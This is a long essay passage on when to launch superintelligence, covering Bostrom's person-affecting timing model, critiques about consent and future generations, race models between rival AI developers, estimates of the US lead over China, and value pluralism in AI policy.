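The 2003 paper also considers someone who wants to maximise wellbeing but holds the person-affecting view. For this person, people alive today have to survive to enjoy the settlement of the stars, so humanity's survival alone isn't enough. Bostrom concluded that such a person should emphasise speed more, and balance the risk of people dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

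Suppose that waiting a century to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, would cut the risk from it from 20 to 10 per cent. Waiting would be clearly worthwhile on the impersonal view, as long as other dangers add less than 10 percentage points, but a terrible choice on the person-affecting view, because almost everyone alive today would be dead before the launch. People who hold different views can therefore want opposite policies even if they agree on every forecast.

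### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom (2026) works out the person-affecting side in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares AI development to risky heart surgery rather than to Russian roulette, the comparison its critics often make, because a patient who refuses the operation will die of the disease anyway.

People alive today have about 40 years left on average, because life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age a little over 30. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average (1 / 0.0007). If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it now raises life expectancy when:

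(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left, the cutoff would be 33 per cent. Better lives would also raise the cutoff. If those 60 years were twice as good as life today, it would be 67 per cent, and if they were ten times as good, 93 per cent.

### How long to wait

The 97 per cent figure applies only if the choice is between launching now and never launching. Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while people die at a constant rate of 2.5 per cent a year (1/40) until the launch.

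Suppose an immediate launch has a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone, and research cuts that risk by a tenth each year. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so 2 per cent of people die because of the delay. The gain and the loss roughly cancel out, and the best delay is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the first year of waiting lowers it by 5 points, while 1.25 per cent of people die because of the delay, so the best delay is much longer.

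Rearranging Bostrom's formula gives the level to which the risk should fall before launch:

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. With no progress in safety, the cutoff is 97 per cent, as before. It falls to 69 per cent if research cuts the risk by 1 per cent a year, to 19 per cent if it cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, and to 3 per cent if it halves the risk every year. So even on these assumptions, someone should accept a 97 per cent risk only if they think more safety research would not reduce it.

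The table gives some of the delays that maximise life expectancy in this model.

| Yearly cut in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

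Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety research is slow but still makes progress. If research is very fast, a short delay is enough. If it achieves almost nothing, people die during the delay while the risk barely falls.

The constant death rate overstates the harm of waiting. A rate of 2.5 per cent means 200 million deaths a year, but about 170,000 people die each day, which is only about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of the population. People have about 40 years left on average, but most will die towards the end of that period, not at an even rate. With a death rate of 1 per cent, which allows for people getting older while they wait, the delay increases from eight months to more than eight years, and the risk at launch falls from 19 per cent to 8 per cent. This simplification matters more than most of the refinements Bostrom adds later.

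### What moves the best date

The first refinement is to discount the future, as Jones does. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 of today's years, and a life expectancy of 40 years is worth 18. The now-or-never cutoff falls from 97 to 44 per cent, and the best launch date generally moves later.

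If life after the launch is better as well as longer, the best launch date is earlier. The improvement in quality of life can also reverse the effect of discounting, because an impatient person who expects a much better life wants it to start soon.

People may also value each extra year less as their lives get longer. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom accounts for this by making the value of extra years diminish modestly, at a rate taken from health economics, which moves the date later again. The table adds these assumptions one at a time.

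| Assumptions | 50% risk, cut by 1% a year | 20% risk, cut by 10% a year | 50% risk, cut by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 29.1 years | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| And life after launch twice as good | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years |
| And extra years worth less | 4.4 years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

When research is slow, the recommended delay ranges from zero to 29 years depending only on value judgements. Those judgements change it by a few years at most if research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year.

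Giving priority to people who are worse off favors an earlier launch. The poor and the sick have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and many of them will die before the odds improve. Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even though their populations are younger.

Age divides people even more sharply. Suppose the risk is again 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, and an 80-year-old has a 6 per cent chance of dying in the next 12 months. Waiting a year adds about 2 percentage points to this person's chance of survival by making the launch safer, but takes away nearly 5 because they may die first. A healthy 20-year-old gains almost the same 2 points and loses less than a tenth of a point. If each cares only about their own survival, the older person should want a launch now and the younger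 one should want to wait. Their interests conflict even if they agree about all the facts and value a long life equally.

Someone might argue that old people have already had a full life, and that years beyond about 70 add little. If so, the best delay would be much longer, because the young would be risking their normal share of life for extra years that hardly count. Bostrom thinks people who say this are really objecting to illness and loneliness, which a successful superintelligence could remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

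### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research is unlikely to progress at a constant rate. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Researchers could then test the actual system instead of guessing from weaker models, and use it to help with the research.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and research cuts the risk by 5 per cent a year until then. Once AGI exists, research cuts the risk by 70 per cent a year for about four months, 25 per cent over the following year, then 5 per cent a year and finally 2 per cent. With an initial risk of 20 per cent, the best pause between having AGI and launching it is about nine months. If the decision-maker could also bring AGI forward, the best course, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth",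 would be to skip the five years and then pause for 16 months.

If nobody knows how dangerous the system is, it is better to launch when the tests look good than to fix a date in advance. In the five-year scenario, waiting for good test results raises the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent.

The advice to hurry depends on the burst of progress, and the rates behind it are assumptions. If the important safety problems need years of slow basic research, hurrying to AGI uses up the time for solving them. The advice also assumes that whoever reaches AGI will be able to pause there. Several competing companies could reach AGI within months of each other, and each might then be afraid to pause. Bostrom acknowledges that a leader has less scope to pause when competition is fierce.

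He also lists ways in which a pause could do harm:

- If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more.
- Development may move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military programmes.
- If chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime, AI may leap ahead dangerously when the pause ends.
- A temporary ban may become permanent. On the person-affecting view this is especially bad, because everyone alive would then die without the benefits.

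Bostrom is least worried about a leading developer pausing by using up some of its lead, because that pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium could last longer than it should, and a strictly enforced international ban is the most likely to become permanent. He doesn't estimate how likely any of these failures are. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that several of these failures involve a pause that doesn't stop development, so they aren't arguments against one that does. That is fair, but a government has to consider how any policy might fail, including a policy of hurrying.

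### The dependence on radical life extension

Nobody knows whether superintelligence could stop people ageing. Bostrom told a commenter that he had chosen the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, as an illustration. But doubt about life extension alone weakens the argument less than one might expect. Suppose there is only a 10 per cent chance of living 1,400 years and people otherwise get 60. The average is 194 years, and the now-or-never cutoff is still 79 per cent. A small chance of an enormous gain dominates the calculation, as it did in *Astronomical Waste*. Adding a 3 per cent discount rate lowers the cutoff to 19 per cent, so the argument is much weaker for people who doubt life extension and also care less about the distant future.

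An average can also hide who gets the extra years. If the treatments reach only the rich, everyone else takes the same risk of extinction for little or no gain.

Medicine might also slow ageing without superintelligence, which would make waiting much less deadly. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 per cent within five years. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI with a lower risk of dying than they would now face by waiting 10. One commenter complained that he never estimates how likely this is, although he models the progress of safety research in great detail. This is a serious gap, because a good chance of such a breakthrough would strengthen the case for waiting even among people who care only about their own lives.

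### What people want besides a long life

Jan Kulveit, commenting on Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objected that ordinary people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom discusses care for relatives but thinks it may roughly cancel out, because grandparents might accept a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while younger people might want an earlier one to save their parents. This argument does not address people's concern for generations not yet born.

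Another commenter tested how much that would matter by changing the simplest model to assume that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. People would expect to live another 1,008 years rather than 1,120, and by the model's formula the risk at launch would fall from about 19 to 6 per cent. The short delays therefore depend on people caring almost nothing about future generations. Commenters disagreed about whether people do care. Some cited policies on climate change and nuclear waste as evidence that they do, and others cited falling birth rates and low government spending on the distant future as evidence that they don't.

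The simplest model also treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97 per cent of people, if the survivors live for 1,400 years in both cases. Most people would be horrified by a plan to kill 97 per cent of humanity for the benefit of the rest. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's survival should find the gamble worse, because it will probably leave nobody alive. Bostrom replied that he never meant to call a 97 per cent risk acceptable. The model shows only that the technology raises life expectancy if the risk is below that level, and it ignores fairness and much else. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing a technology to advance, even if the consequences are the same.

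### Consent to a shared risk

The comparison with surgery is weakest on who bears the risk and who consents to it. A heart patient chooses the operation and risks only their own life, while a company that launches superintelligence would risk the lives of everyone on Earth, including people who had refused.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls it shocking that Bostrom's 2026 paper has "not a word about consent". He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a complete ban, which even he thinks may go too far. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He expects most people to reject even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, but he cites no survey.

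Bostrom had answered a similar point from Kulveit by arguing that people can study the best time to launch without settling who has the right to choose it. In the same way, a doctor can work out the odds of surgery to help a patient decide, even though the final decision is the patient's. This argument defends doing the calculation, but it does not justify a company or government acting on it.

Supporters of speed can reply that people who die during a delay haven't consented to it either, and that a government takes part in their deaths if it bans a technology that would have saved them. But many people think a company needs a stronger justification for launching a dangerous system, which exposes people to a new threat, than a government needs for delaying treatments for diseases it didn't cause. The public can also end a delay if it changes its mind, but nobody can reverse a launch that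 kills everyone.

A majority vote wouldn't solve the whole problem. Children can't vote, although they have the most years to lose, and a majority of old or sick voters could impose on the young a risk that makes sense only for the old or sick. If people have a right not to be exposed to a serious risk of death, a vote by others does not obviously remove that right.

Häggström also accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim here is that humanity should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying would be best if only existing people counted. Bostrom says he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics, but that it is worth studying separately because it may be one component of a more plausible view. He also states in the paper that its analysis does not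 by itself support any particular policy. But in the conclusion he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without repeating in that sentence that this holds only on the person-affecting view. A policymaker who remembers the analogy without that assumption will come away with advice that the calculation doesn't support.

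## Weighing national advantage against restraint

Jones's and Bostrom's calculations add up the wellbeing of people everywhere, so the result is the same whether a cure or a catastrophe comes from an American laboratory or a Chinese one. Governments, however, care a great deal about which country builds advanced AI first. How much safety they should give up to stay ahead depends on why they want to be ahead.

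### Why a country might want a lead

One reason to want a lead in AI is security. A country with better AI can find security flaws in its own computer systems before an enemy does, and an enemy that expects to lose a war is less likely to start one. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) traces the second idea to the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, who thought that a large enough advantage in power keeps the peace. Someone who wants a lead only for security can compare it directly with restraint, since both are ways of keeping people safe. If a delay prevents more harm from accidents and misuse than it adds by helping a rival, they should accept the delay. They should also give up the whole lead in return for an agreement that would make the country just as safe.

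A lead can also protect a political order. In a 2025 submission to the American government that Abiri quotes, OpenAI wanted American-led AI to prevail over autocratic AI built by the Chinese Communist Party. For this purpose, a country needs to reach the decisive technology first, and the margin hardly matters. Losing a month therefore does almost no harm to a country that is twelve months ahead, but it could remove that protection entirely if the country is only one month ahead.

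Some people also want their country to be first for its own sake, as they might want it to win the most Olympic medals. President Trump, quoted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), said that "whoever wins AI, wins" without naming a further purpose. To someone with this motive, every month lost matters even if nobody is less safe or less free, and better information about Chinese intentions would not change how much it matters.

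Most politicians probably have all of these motives, and a phrase like "global AI dominance" fits any of them. It helps to ask whether they would still want the lead if a treaty guaranteed the same security, and whether they would if the rival were a friendly democracy. Someone who cares only about security would not want it under the treaty. Someone who cares about the political order might still want it under the treaty but not against a friendly democracy, and someone who wants to win for its own sake would want it in both cases.

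### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of how rivalry erodes safety. It works like this:

1. Each of n teams has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI first.
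4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how bad the team thinks a rival's victory would be. At an enmity of 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's working AI would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, and that one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each victory it takes from a rival is worth s × e, because with probability s the AI works and the team gets 1 instead of 1 − e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

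se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

At that point, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

With two teams, a μ of 1 and an enmity of 1, both teams end up with a safety level of one half, so there is a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Neither team gains from the race, because each still has the same even chance of winning as if neither had cut any precautions. If enmity falls to 0.5, the formula gives full safety and no risk of disaster.

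The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to other cases, keeping μ at 1. At this value, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
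| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in every row. (The exception comes when ability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams gamble, and in a larger field a weak team is less likely to win.)

More information also raises the risk of disaster. A team that knows it is weak will take risks because it would rarely win otherwise. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader must account for the runner-up, who could still overtake it by dropping precautions. The leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by its enmity. With a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 1 gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80 per cent risk of disaster, while an enmity of 0.5 gives a safety level of 0.4 and a 60 per cent risk.

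This does not mean that secrecy is the answer. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder for rivals to build the trust they need to make agreements. Their model leaves out such agreements. It also assumes that one team wins outright and that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a company that comes second can still release a dangerous AI model.

### Enmity as a value weight

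Two people can agree about how many teams there are, how capable the teams are and how dangerous the technology is, and still want different levels of safety because one of them minds losing more. Enmity is therefore a value judgment about how much it matters who wins compared with whether disaster strikes.

Suppose the leading country can launch a powerful AI now with a 20 per cent risk of disaster, or pause and halve that risk. If it pauses, a rival may overtake it and launch its own with the same 20 per cent risk. On the model's scale, launching now is worth 0.8. Pausing is better as long as the chance of being overtaken stays below the following limits.

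| Enmity | Highest acceptable chance of being overtaken |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 11% |

Someone who wants to win for its own sake has some enmity towards every rival, even the friendliest. But if the disaster could kill everyone, it would be strange to call second place even a twentieth as bad, so pride can justify only a little extra risk. Someone who wants to protect democracy might put enmity close to 1 against a dictatorship, meaning that losing would be almost as bad as the disaster, and close to 0 against an ally. For someone who cares only about security, enmity depends on what the rival would do after winning, and a good agreement could lower it.

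People's hostility towards rivals also rests partly on forecasts. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) recounts conversations with friends who favoured racing because they thought a rival's values would probably be worse. She asked whether foreign values would lead to worse results than local ones, since any people with vast intelligence to help them might make a similarly good world. Her friends replied that a more foolish rival could lock in a bad version of its values before thinking them through. This disagreement is partly about how governments behave once they have enormous power, and there is some historical evidence on that.

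Grace also uses simple games to work out when having a rival is a reason to race. In an ordinary arms race, each side owns 10 units and spends 1 if it builds weapons, and a side that builds alone takes the other's 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each side does better to build whatever the other does. Grace then adds a 50 per cent chance that building destroys everything both sides own. If the rival builds, a side loses an average of 6 by building too and 10 by holding back. If the rival holds back, a side loses an average of 1 by building and nothing by holding back. Each side should therefore copy the other, and if both hold back, neither has a reason to start building.

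On these numbers, a side should always build if the chance of destruction is below 45 per cent and never build if it is above 90. But these limits depend on a rival's victory being as bad as destruction, which is an enmity of 1. If the winner took 5 units instead of 10, the limits would drop to about 27 and 80 per cent.

Safety research that helps both sides further weakens the case for racing. In another of Grace's examples, the best choice is to put everything into safety, even though unaligned AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, the rival puts everything into speed and has somewhat worse values, and complete safety means giving up any chance of being first. This holds provided that half of the safety benefit also reaches the rival, because losing to a safer rival is then better than winning with an unsafe AI. Grace says her models are probably not very good, but they do show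 that the existence of a rival is not enough to justify racing.

### How far ahead the United States is

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the leading models as of 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 now led with 368. Using a different index, the research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026.

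The gap is wider in cybersecurity, the area that matters most for national defence. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the figure in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

If American development stopped completely and Chinese developers kept up the frontier's recent pace, they would draw level on general tests after 93 days and in cybersecurity after about six months. The six-week delay would use up 45 per cent of the general lead, or about a fifth of the lead in cybersecurity. There are several reasons, however, not to treat these leads as the length of time the United States could safely pause.

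- **The date matters.** Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, because an open model stands still until its successor arrives.
- **The test matters.** The forum post *How far behind are open models?* put the gap at 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions and only 4 to 6 on public ones. Developers can train on public questions, intentionally or not, so the larger figure may be closer to the truth.
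- **The best models may be missing.** As Raschka says, laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. This is true of both countries, and Thorbecke notes that the Chinese company Alibaba keeps its most powerful model closed. The comparison is therefore between open and closed models, not strictly between China and the United States.
- **The follower's speed may change.** At half the frontier's pace, Chinese developers would need 186 days to draw level. They could slow down if they have been learning from American models, or speed up if they get more chips.

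Opinions differ on how much Chinese developers depend on American models. American companies accuse them of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) writes that the accusation seemed to gain support when American defences against distillation grew stronger and two quiet months for Chinese AI followed. Kimi K3.1 Pro then came out despite those defences, which 佘 takes as evidence that not all Chinese progress comes from copying. One release cannot show how much of that progress depends on copying. But if a substantial share does, an American pause would also slow China down, and the American lead would last longer than the figures suggest.

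A lead in chips lasts longer than a lead in models. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. A country that stops training models for six weeks keeps its chips and can meanwhile use them for safety research or to serve customers.

A delay by one company does not set its country back by the same amount of time. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index, with Google's best model close behind. If Anthropic waits and the others do not, Anthropic may lose its place while the American lead over China stays the same.

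### Whether restraint costs any advantage

The argument that any slowdown hands the lead to a rival is strongest if AI can speed up AI research. A country a few months ahead could then use its models to build better ones sooner, and its lead would grow. Abiri cites a 2018 report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which argued that the advantages of leadership in AI compound until nobody can catch up. He also quotes Amodei's warning to Congress in 2023 that a pause would give power to adversaries who do not share American values. On this view, time matters most just before AI starts to speed up AI research, when safety work may also be most urgent.

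Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts that national security is the goal and asks whether removing safety rules achieves it. He doubts that a lead in AI lasts. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, even though Americans had far more money and computing power throughout. Abiri concludes that countries that drop their safety rules get a temporary benefit but take on permanent risks.

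The later figures support only part of this. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew wide attention in early 2025, was 130 days behind the American frontier at release, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. Any particular ability does spread within months. Yet nearly two years after DeepSeek-R1, the leading public model was still American, so a small lead can last. Abiri accepts that sacrificing safety might be rational if a year of superiority were decisive, so the disagreement is about whether a lead of that length will become decisive.

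He also argues that rules need not slow companies down. British financial regulators let firms test new products under supervision, which cut the time to authorisation by 40 per cent. The median time American regulators took to review a new medicine fell from 26.6 months, before a 1992 law gave them deadlines and money, to about 9.9 months in the decade to 2022. An analysis of 58 studies found that environmental rules tend to encourage innovation.

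These examples show that a good regulator is faster than a bad one, but not that companies with rules move faster than companies without them. Firms that enter a testing scheme may already be better than those that stay out, and the investors who wanted clear rules in one survey Abiri cites were talking about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. His evidence also shows regulation slowing a company down, since Baidu waited about six months to release its chatbot ERNIE Bot while Chinese officials assessed its security. Later models got through within weeks, once the paperwork was standard.

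Abiri's most important point is that speed without safeguards can make a country less secure. If an American company releases a model that can help design a virus, America's enemies can use it too. Weak security also makes it easier for a rival to steal the model. Screening orders for synthetic DNA or testing models for dangerous abilities can therefore protect a country, even if it slows the country's companies a little.

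The armed forces face a similar problem. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that putting unreliable AI into weapons and critical infrastructure to beat China may instead weaken the United States against it, because adversaries could exploit the flaws and commanders could act on wrong information. The paper contrasts this approach with that of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Hiroshima bomb and supported its use. During the arms race with the Soviet Union, Starr worked out how much risk nuclear power could reasonably impose on the public, and proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people. A country can evidently compete and set limits at the same time. But the paper is about where the military uses AI, and someone could accept all of it and still want laboratories to train better models as fast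 as possible.

China has also regulated AI during the race. Since 2023, its binding rules for generative AI have required security assessments and loyalty to "core socialist values". Thorbecke reports that Chinese companies have also begun to do more about safety. Tencent published an 81-page report on its latest model with the results of outside tests, and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Safety reports had been rare. In one analysis Thorbecke cites, only 3.6 per cent of 857 model releases since 2021 came with one. None of these steps was a pause, so we can infer little from them about what China would do if the United States stopped.

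The evidence is strongest for security measures and tests that keep dangerous abilities away from enemies, and these measures and tests may not reduce national advantage at all. The evidence for a long halt by one country is much weaker. Abiri's argument is mostly about safety rules, and it doesn't support the much stronger claim that the United States could stop for a year without losing anything.

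### Light regulation as a national value

Restraint can also seem harmful because people see light regulation as part of what they are defending. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six US Senate subcommittee hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She grouped the statements by theme and found that industry witnesses often presented AI as hugely beneficial and as inevitable. She calls a third theme "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are building technology that promotes the country's values and interests.

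Rijul Gupta, the chief executive of DeepMedia AI, told senators that China's approach to technology was driven by the state, Europe's by rights and America's by the market, and warned them against adopting China's regulations. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia wanted them to balance security and the danger of abuse against keeping America's lead. IBM's Christina Montgomery asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Senator Chris Coons worried that China was building AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party, and wanted AI that would strengthen open markets, open societies and democracy.

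A legislator who sees free markets as part of the political order that a lead in AI is supposed to protect will consider a strict safety law a defeat even if the country stays ahead. This legislator objects to restraint both because it loses time and because it makes the country more like China. Evidence that a law would cause no delay answers only the first objection, and avoiding resemblance to China can become a sacred value, one the legislator refuses to trade off against other benefits.

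Leach thinks senators took up these ideas from industry, but her evidence for that is weaker. Coons spoke at the first hearing, before Dally or Gupta had testified, so he cannot have got his view from their testimony. Senators and executives may have picked up the ideas separately from the same newspapers.

### The same lead seen from China

Chinese officials also talk about AI in terms of rivalry. Abiri quotes President Xi Jinping, who in April 2025 called AI a strategic technology, urged the party to master advanced chips and basic software, and warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". In the *People's Daily*, the computer scientist Wen Gao called AI the "strategic commanding height" of competition among major powers. Both statements reflect a wish to lead, or at least not to depend on anyone else.

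Chinese officials have also complained of unfairness. In 2023, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, accused an unnamed developed country of seeking "technological hegemony" and obstructing other countries' development. At the Bletchley summit that year, vice minister Wu Zhaohui said that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI. Someone can want this equality without wanting to be ahead of anyone.

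Amodei's proposal that democracies should slow down only as far as their lead allows looks very different from this position. Chen (2026), writing in the Communist Party newspaper *Global Times*, reports that China's foreign ministry said such talk fuelled fear and "vicious competition". Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan University, told the paper that AI governance should not lock in existing advantages or hold back other countries. 佘 doubts the American companies' sincerity, since they called for brakes on AI while releasing one flagship model after another.

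According to *The Tragedy of Productivity*, one advantage of joint restraint is that competitors keep their relative positions. The United States would therefore keep its lead, while China would give up its hope of catching up. Someone in Beijing who thought an American victory would be a disaster might reject a freeze for the same reason that someone in Washington would accept it. A deal that left China free to close the gap might be rejected in Washington instead.

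Shared danger could still make an agreement worthwhile for both countries. The safety framework that Beijing published in September 2026 names loss of control as a risk, and Thorbecke argues that a government so attached to control has little reason to let machines threaten the party's power. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, has said that AI systems able to improve themselves will require international cooperation. Grace points out that China may have more influence than Americans often assume. If only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China could get an American slowdown by offering to slow down too, provided that each side could check that the other had done so.

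## Choosing when the values share no common scale

The calculations so far all measure outcomes on one scale. Jones uses utility and Bostrom uses years of life, while in the model of racing teams a rival's victory is some fraction as bad as a disaster. A minister choosing an AI policy may doubt that any single unit can measure safety, economic and medical benefit, and national advantage.

Suppose the minister has three options. Under acceleration, developers train and release models as fast as they like. Under conditional pacing, they may move to a more capable model only after the last one has passed safety tests. Under a halt, they stop. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 100. The last three columns are weighted averages, with weights listed in the order safety, benefit, national advantage.

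| Policy | Safety | Benefit | National advantage | Equal weights | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 20 | 100 | 100 | **73.3** | 60 | 36 |
| Conditional pacing | 70 | 60 | 70 | 66.7 | **67.5** | 69 |
| Halt | 100 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 | 50 | **80** |

If benefit and national advantage split the remaining weight equally, acceleration wins when safety has less than 41 per cent of the total, pacing wins between 41 and 68 per cent, and a halt wins above 68 per cent. The minister needs a reason to prefer one set of weights to another, and some philosophers think there may be none.

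### Conflicting values and a common scale

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave the classic statement of this view, which philosophers call value pluralism, in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. He argued that people have many ultimate aims, that some of these conflict, and that nobody can grade them all on one scale. To think otherwise, he wrote, is to treat a moral decision as something "which a slide rule could, in principle, perform".

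In the same lecture, Berlin still wanted people to weigh liberty against equality, justice, happiness, security and public order. In a passage reprinted in The Dish's *Quote For The Day* (2014), he recommended trading "so much liberty for so much equality", because otherwise the worst may happen. So a pluralist can favour a compromise such as conditional pacing, but cannot prove by calculation that it is the right one.

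Pluralism also differs from relativism. In an address published in The New York Review of Books, Berlin described the relativist as someone who prefers coffee, meets someone who prefers champagne, and thinks there is no more to say. A pluralist thinks people can understand why another person's aim is worth pursuing, even if they reject it. For example, someone who wants a halt can see why national strength matters to someone who wants to accelerate. Berlin took the idea of pluralism from Machiavelli, who believed the virtues of a strong state and those of a good Christian were incompatible and offered no higher standard for choosing between them.

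Some conflicts between values are unavoidable. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, Berlin wrote that "total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs", and he thought it a conceptual truth that some great goods cannot exist together. In AI policy, the conflict over national advantage is plainly unavoidable, since two rivals cannot both be ahead. The conflict between safety and medical progress is less clearly so, because better methods of controlling AI might reconcile them.

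Two goods can conflict even when they share a common scale. Someone with $50 may be unable to buy both shoes and a week's food, but can still compare them. Pluralists therefore need a further argument to show that conflicting values lack a common scale.

### A small improvement

*Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) distinguishes incommensurable values, which no single unit can measure, from incomparable options, between which no comparison holds at all. People often confuse the two, but options can still be comparable when the values involved are incommensurable. For example, no unit measures what both a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement add to a life, but the achievement clearly adds more.

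The legal philosopher Joseph Raz defended the stronger idea that some options really are incomparable, though he called them "incommensurable". One of his arguments, which Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, traces to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, is now known as the small-improvement argument. Chang illustrates it with a choice between careers in law and philosophy. If neither is better, an extra $1,000 in salary does not make the legal career better than the philosophical one, although it would if the two had been exactly equal. Here is the same argument about AI policy:

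1. Conditional pacing is neither better nor worse overall than acceleration.
2. A slightly improved version of pacing, with the same tests but one day less paperwork, is better than the original version.
3. The improved version is still not better than acceleration, because one day is too little to settle such a large question.
4. If pacing and acceleration were equally good, anything better than pacing would also be better than acceleration. The improved version is better than pacing but not better than acceleration, so the two are not equally good.
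5. Pacing is therefore neither better than acceleration, nor worse, nor equally good.

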